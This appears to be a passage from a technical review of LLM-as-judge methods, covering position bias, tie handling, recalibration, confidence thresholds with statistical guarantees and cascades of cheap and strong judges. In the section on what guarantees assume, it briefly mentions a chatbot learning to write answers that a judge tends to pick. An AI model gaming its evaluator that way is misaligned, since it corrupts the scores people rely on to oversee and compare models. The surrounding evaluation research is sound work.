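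*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate preference for each pair and allows ties. The method updates its estimates as verdicts arrive from LLM judges and people, and also estimates each human rater's typical errors. The researchers applied it to three LLM judges that compared summaries in both orders. The table's second column shows their estimates of position bias converted into probabilities, leaving ties aside.

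| Judge | Chance of picking the second of two equally good summaries | Chose the second in both orders | Chose the first in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55% | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 794 | 1 |

Claude Haiku 4.5's lean towards the second position is remarkable because the model gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, although that test used a different task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges with different biases cancels position effects. Combining these three judges wouldn't cancel them, because all three lean the same way.

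All three methods assume that a judge's position effect is constant. For a judge like Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose position bias changed direction between datasets, a single estimate would hide much of the bias on each dataset.

### Ties and contradictions

When a judge may declare a tie, it produces three probabilities in each order, one for each response winning and one for a tie. A common rule records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and chooses the outcome with the largest total. In this invented example, the judge chooses X in one order and Y in the other.

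| Outcome | X first | Y first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is better | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Tie | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Y is better | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The judge picked X in the first run and Y in the second. The common rule counts this as a tie, although neither run's verdict was a tie. Adding the probabilities gives X the win, because the judge gave X a higher probability in the first run than it gave Y in the second.

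Wang, Song and colleagues wanted to reduce contradictions between verdicts. A judge contradicts itself if it prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, or if it calls P equal to Q and Q equal to R but prefers P to R. The researchers found that most contradictions involved ties. The table shows the share of four-answer groups that contained a contradiction and the share of pairwise verdicts that exactly matched the label.

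| Judge | Contradictions, common rule | Contradictions, added probabilities | Exact match, common rule | Exact match, added probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Contradictions fell by roughly three-quarters or more for every judge. Accuracy rose too, but the common rule was at a disadvantage because its ties count as wrong whenever the label names a winner. Even settling those ties with a coin toss would raise the match rate, so a comparison with coin tosses would show how much the probabilities contribute.

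Fewer contradictions don't make the verdicts correct either. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never contradict itself.

The researchers also tried keeping the verdict from whichever order had the lower perplexity, meaning the judge model found the text more predictable. This also reduced contradictions, but less than adding the probabilities did for three of the four judges compared. For the fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, it left fewer contradictions than adding the probabilities did (4.8% against 6.3%).

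### What a second order costs and misses

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. At the rates in Li and colleagues' timing test, judging a million pairs this way would cost about $88 with JEV and $24,400 with GPT-6 Astra.

Some judges don't need a second call with the order swapped when the first verdict has high confidence. About 70% of JEV's verdicts on Li and colleagues' preference pairs had a confidence of 0.9 or more in the first order, and almost none of those flipped after the swap. Skipping the second call at the same cutoff would have missed most of Qwen3.5 27B's flips.

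Averaging a judge's confidence over the two orders doesn't expose errors that it makes in both. The models that Yu and colleagues tested were almost as confident in those errors as in their correct verdicts.

Averaging can also pick the worse response when the verdict changes with the order. Suppose X is better, but the judge prefers Y on content by 2 in log-odds and favours whichever response comes first by 3. It gives X a 73% probability of being better when X comes first and less than 1% when Y does. The average gives Y 63%, so the user loses the correct verdict that position bias had produced by luck when X came first.

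A mean near one half is also ambiguous. A judge that gives X 0.55 in one order and 0.50 in the other has a mean of 0.525, almost the same as the 0.52 of the judge that was 97% sure of X and then 92% sure of Y. The first judge found the answers nearly equal, while the second chose by position. BPE is about 1 bit for both, and Badshah and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises position bias without measuring it.

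A user who stores both probabilities can tell these cases apart, because the effect of position is 0.1 in one and 3 in the other. A tie may be the right result for the close pair, while a different judge might find a clear winner in the other.

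## Can confidence be corrected or thresholded so that it can be trusted?

With enough labelled pairs, users can correct the general level of a judge's confidence, or set a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts close to a chosen target. Both methods depend on new pairs resembling the labelled ones. Neither helps much when a judge is about as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

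### Recalibrating on labelled pairs

Recalibration replaces each confidence score with the judge's accuracy on labelled pairs where its confidence was similar. If a judge was right on 80% of the labelled pairs where its confidence was about 0.95, a new verdict at 0.95 gets a corrected confidence of 0.80.

The simplest version, temperature scaling, fits a single number *T*. For a choice between two answers, it divides the log-odds of the confidence *p* by *T* to get the corrected confidence *p′*:

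$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This has the same effect as changing the softmax temperature, but the user picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled pairs.

This correction is monotone, so it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. It can therefore lower ECE but can't change AUROC. Recalibration helps people who read the confidence as a probability, but those who only want to choose which verdicts to accept can do just as well with a well-chosen threshold on the uncorrected confidence.

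Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for JEV on each of three tasks, then measured log loss on items they had held back.

| Task | Fitted *T* | A confidence of 0.95 becomes | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.989 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.797 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.660 | 0.496 | 0.304 |

The temperatures adjust confidence in opposite directions, so no single correction would suit this judge. On RewardBench and JudgeBench, the correction made the probabilities worse. The fitting sets were small (64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench), so a few unusual pairs can shift the fitted temperature.

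Even the improvement on HaluEval is doubtful. Many of JEV's apparent errors there were labeling mistakes, so a temperature of 4.45 may partly reflect wrong labels rather than overconfidence.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed selective evaluation, in which the judge's verdict counts only if its confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise the judge abstains. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α, and the method looks for a λ that satisfies

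$$\Pr\bigl(\text{verdict matches the human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

When several people rated a pair, the human label is their majority choice. λ comes from a limited sample of labelled pairs, the calibration set, so an unlucky sample can give a bad threshold. The user therefore also chooses δ, the acceptable chance of a bad threshold. With α and δ both at 0.1, at least nine calibration sets in ten should give a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

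To find λ, the method starts at a high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the calibration verdicts it accepts and the errors among them. It computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ. If the bound is no higher than α, the method tries a slightly lower threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

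Suppose 100 calibration verdicts pass a threshold and five are wrong. The upper bound on the error rate is 9.1%, so the threshold meets a 10% target. With six errors the bound is 10.3% and the threshold fails, although the observed error rate is only 6%. Even with no errors, at least 22 verdicts must pass before the bound drops below 10%.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence measure is poor, but the method then abstains more, because errors occur even at strict thresholds.

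### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues found that token probabilities and stated confidence both overestimated agreement with people, so they developed Simulated Annotators. The prompt contains five comparisons with one person's choices, and the judge predicts that person's choice on a new pair. The judge does this for five people, and the method averages the five token probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

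The researchers also ran the method with random choices in the examples, and with the majority's choices instead of individuals'. The table gives their results for GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, and TL;DR, a set of summaries.

| Confidence measure | ECE, AlpacaEval | AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, TL;DR | AUROC, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
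| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random choices | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority's choices | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individuals' choices | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Random choices produced most of the improvement in calibration, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating people. Real choices mattered more for AUROC on TL;DR, where random ones did barely better than token probability.

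The method helped weaker judges too. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, AUROC rose from 0.457, slightly worse than chance, to 0.632.

### From cheap judges to strong ones

Jung and colleagues combined three judges into a cascade. Mistral-7B judges every pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges the pairs on which Mistral is not confident enough, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the pairs that are still undecided. If GPT-4 Turbo isn't confident enough either, the pair gets no verdict. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, calibrated only on pairs that the earlier judges left undecided. Each threshold has at most a δ/3 chance of being bad, so the chance that any of the three is bad is at most δ.

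All three judges date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the results are still useful as a test of the method. The researchers repeated each experiment over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test pairs, with δ at 0.1, and counted how often agreement on the accepted test pairs reached the target. For comparison, they used the target itself as the cutoff for GPT-4 Turbo's confidence, accepting, for example, every verdict with confidence above 0.9 when the target was 90%.

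| Dataset and target | Cascade, pairs accepted | Cascade, runs on target | GPT-4 at face value, pairs accepted | GPT-4 at face value, runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 72.0% | 2.4% |

The cascade met its guarantee on all three datasets but left 37% to 57% of the pairs without a verdict. On Chatbot Arena, it agreed with people on 85.8% of the pairs it accepted, while GPT-4 Turbo with the same five prompts agreed with them on 78.5% of all pairs.

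When the researchers dropped the safety margin from the threshold search and accepted any threshold whose observed error rate was below the target, GPT-4 Turbo met the target in only 48% to 57% of runs.

Whether the cascade saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. With five, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 Turbo once about every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and accepted 60.9% of pairs, 2.3 points fewer than with five. At a lower target of 80% agreement, a cascade with one simulated annotator accepted 77.6% of pairs at about a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's cost.

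The cascade's abstentions were partly on pairs that people disagree about. The researchers collected three to five new human votes on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. The majority's share of the votes averaged 90.2% on pairs the cascade judged and 81.5% on pairs it abstained from judging. Neither differences in length nor overlap in wording between the two responses explained the abstentions.

Still, people mostly agreed on the rejected pairs too. On average, 81.5% of people sided with the majority, compared with the 75% expected from random votes among three people and 69% among five. Many abstentions must therefore reflect the judges' own limits.

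### SCOPE's guarantee

*SCOPE*, which Badshah and colleagues developed two years later, has a weaker guarantee, which lets it accept more verdicts. It derives confidence from bidirectional preference entropy, computed by judging each pair in both orders. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a user might draw, but it doesn't separately limit the chance of drawing a bad one.

The rule for choosing a threshold is short. If *n* calibration verdicts pass the threshold and *e* of them are wrong, the threshold is acceptable when

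$$e \le \alpha n - 1$$

SCOPE uses the most permissive threshold that satisfies this. With a 10% target, it allows nine errors among 100 accepted calibration verdicts, while Jung and colleagues' test for a single judge allows five. The difference in allowed error rate shrinks as the calibration set grows. Among 1,000 accepted verdicts, SCOPE allows 99 errors and Jung and colleagues' test allows about 87.

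Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE with the same four judges from 2024 and the same pairs as in their comparison of confidence measures. They used half the pairs for calibration and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows the share of verdicts accepted with a 10% target.

| Judge | MT-bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
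| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 cases. Accepting verdicts with a token probability above 0.9 instead gave error rates above 10% in 11 of the 12 cases, and as high as 25.1%.

SCOPE had to drop very few verdicts when the judge's error rate was already close to the target, as with Qwen2.5-32B, which was wrong on 10.6% of RewardBench pairs. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 26% of MT-bench pairs, and SCOPE had to drop three quarters of its verdicts to meet the target. With a 5% error target, SCOPE accepted only 1.8% of those verdicts, and with a 25% target, it accepted 99.1%.

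Because the average error rate is so close to 10%, the rate must exceed 10% for many individual calibration sets. A user has only one calibration set and can't tell whether the threshold it produces keeps the error rate within 10%. The stricter guarantee is better for someone who needs assurance about that particular threshold, while SCOPE suits someone who will recalibrate often and cares about the long-run average.

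### Training a separate confidence score

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* keeps Jung and colleagues' threshold search but changes the confidence score it uses. The judge is run on each pair with many prompts, each containing a different selection of example choices, and a small neural network combines the resulting probabilities into one score. Training compares a verdict that matches the human label with one that doesn't, and penalises the network unless the matching verdict scores higher by a margin that is also adjusted during training. Unlike monotone recalibration, this method can change which verdicts rank highest.

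For Llama-3-70B, the trained score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 on four datasets, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for Simulated Annotators and 0.55 to 0.75 for token probability. But the network needed about 3,000 additional training examples for each dataset. The number of prompts may also be a problem, because with five simulated annotators and five examples for each, the method's definition gives 155 selections of examples, and the judge must run once per selection.

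The paper also tests how well the guarantee holds with each kind of confidence, using a cascade of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. At least 90% of runs should have reached the target of 85% agreement.

| Dataset | Token probability, accepted | Token probability, on target | Simulated Annotators, accepted | Simulated Annotators, on target | Trained score, accepted | Trained score, on target |
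|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 90.8% | 38.4% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.2% | 87.1% | 51.8% | 90.2% | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR | 43.8% | 74.9% | 45.8% | 73.6% | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 58.6% | 0.0% | 31.0% | 46.9% | 36.9% | 51.6% |

The trained score did best on every dataset, but it fell short of the promised 90% on TL;DR and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In a second cascade that began with Mistral-7B, no method reached 90% on any dataset.

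The paper attributes the shortfall to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with human agreement, but that explanation seems incomplete. The search stops at the first threshold that fails, so uneven confidence should make it stop early and accept too few verdicts. Uneven confidence should not by itself make the search pass bad thresholds more often than δ allows. Chance variation in the test pairs also affects the measured success rates, and could explain some of the shortfall but hardly a rate of zero. Whatever the cause, users should check a threshold on labelled pairs that weren't used to choose it.

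### Sending doubtful pairs to a stronger judge

A cascade can also give every pair a verdict. Li and colleagues had JEV judge each pair in both orders and accepted its verdict if its average confidence was at least 0.9. GPT-6 Astra judged the other pairs without seeing JEV's verdict, and its answer was final. They aimed to match GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at a lower cost and gave no guarantee about agreement with people.

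They used 96 labelled pairs to choose the most permissive threshold that kept accuracy no more than two points below that of GPT-6 Astra alone. They then applied it to 1,610 new pairs.

| New pairs | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy, JEV alone | Accuracy, cascade | Accuracy, GPT-6 Astra alone | Share of GPT-6 Astra's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 26.7% |
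| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| All (1,610) | 31.5% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 41.4% |

The pairs sent on contained 85% of JEV's errors. Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone (95% interval 0.2 to 1.7). A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger judge because the two judges make different mistakes, and JEV was right with high confidence on some pairs that GPT-6 Astra got wrong.

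The whole gain came from RewardBench, where wrong labels may have inflated it. A human re-examined 29 disagreements between the two judges in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs, and sided with GPT-6 Astra on 17 and with JEV on five. The two judges are equally accurate on the full benchmark when scored against the original labels, so this scoring probably overstates the accuracy of JEV and of any cascade that relies on it.

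The same way of choosing a threshold failed with a different stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the fallback. It gave a threshold of 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier RewardBench pairs largely determined the threshold.

Li and colleagues then simulated choosing a threshold many times. When they picked the threshold by its observed loss, the real loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of simulations. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut that share to about 5% with 96 labels. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it further, to 0.6%.

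They tested this safer rule live on two new sets of difficult pairs with known correct answers, using 100 labelled pairs to set each threshold. The resulting thresholds were 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade sent 74% to GPT-6 Astra and matched its accuracy of 90.2%, whereas JEV alone scored 76.1%. The cascade cost 75.5% of GPT-6 Astra's fee, so protecting accuracy meant giving up most of the saving.

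JEV's usefulness as a first judge depends on its confidence as well as its price. When GPT-4.1 mini replaced it, the cascade could accept the first judge's verdict on only 47.8% of RewardBench pairs and 8.1% of JudgeBench pairs. On JudgeBench, the cascade then cost almost as much as using GPT-6 Astra alone.

### Which judge, or which comparison?

Thresholds rely on the assumption that information about a single comparison can show whether its verdict is reliable. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that this assumption failed on six datasets of subjective preferences. The study weighted comparisons by outside signals of reliability, such as the rater's English proficiency, the language of the conversation or the number of reviews. Even the best signal changed log loss by no more than 0.0002 on four datasets, and weighting made the predictions worse on the other two.

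None of the signals named in those results is a judge's confidence in its verdict, so the results are only indirect evidence against thresholds. They do suggest that background facts about a comparison can't replace a good measure of confidence when the labels record personal taste.

Knowing which judges are reliable was more useful, at least on benchmarks with known correct answers. The study weights each judge's vote by the log-odds of its accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, one that is right half the time gets 0, and one that is right 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the other answer. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 70.4% to 73.9% with 38 judges on JudgeBench, and from 90.2% to 93.6% with 104 judges on RewardBench.

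However, the combined probabilities became far too extreme. Log loss on JudgeBench rose from 0.568 to 1.224 because adding up the weights treats the judges' errors as independent, when related models often make the same mistakes. Recalibration reduced it to 0.016. Li also reports that recalibrating the full panel gave a lower log loss than recalibrating only the five most accurate judges (0.019).

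Those recalibrated figures are too good to accept at face value. A log loss of 0.016 means the panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%, although it had been right on only 73.9% of pairs. Recalibration barely changed the ranking of the scores (rank correlation 0.94), so it shouldn't have been able to correct so many wrong verdicts. One possible explanation is that the data always coded the correct answer in the same way, in which case the fitted curve could give that code a high probability regardless of the judges' verdicts. This is a conjecture, but until someone rules it out, the comparison between large and small panels is weak evidence.

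### What a guarantee assumes

Both guarantees assume that new pairs come from the same source as the calibration pairs. This assumption can break if the prompt, the mix of questions or the judge changes, or if a chatbot has learned to write answers the judge tends to pick.

Some changes between the calibration data and the test data do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met each target in more than 90% of runs, although at the 85% target it accepted 55.4% of pairs, down from 63.2%. This was a mild test, because all the questions came from the same website.

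A change of task is a more serious problem, because a threshold calibrated on one benchmark could be far too lax or needlessly strict on another. Li and colleagues' cascade stayed within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on RewardBench with no escalation, but needed a confidence threshold of 0.8 to do so on HaluEval and 0.99 on JudgeBench.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the accepted verdicts as a group. Suppose 90% of them concern everyday chat, with an error rate of 5%, and 10% concern mathematics, with an error rate of 55%. The overall error rate is 10%, which meets a 10% target even though most of the mathematics verdicts are wrong. If mathematics grows to 30% of the accepted verdicts, the overall error rate doubles to 20%, although the judge hasn't changed. A user who needs a guarantee for mathematics has to calibrate on mathematics pairs separately, which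 requires more labels.

An overall error rate also hides differences between individual verdicts. The table shows JEV's errors on RM-Bench pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate.

| JEV's confidence, averaged over both orders | Verdicts | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 151 | 26 | 17.2% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 215 | 26 | 12.1% |
| 0.99 or above | 354 | 5 | 1.4% |
| All at 0.90 or above | 720 | 57 | 7.9% |

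A confidence threshold of 0.9 would meet a 10% error target on these pairs, but about one in six verdicts just above the threshold is wrong.

The guarantee does not cover the pairs the judge rejects, which are often the closest or hardest comparisons. If one chatbot does better on easy questions and another on hard ones, a win rate calculated only from accepted verdicts can favour the first.
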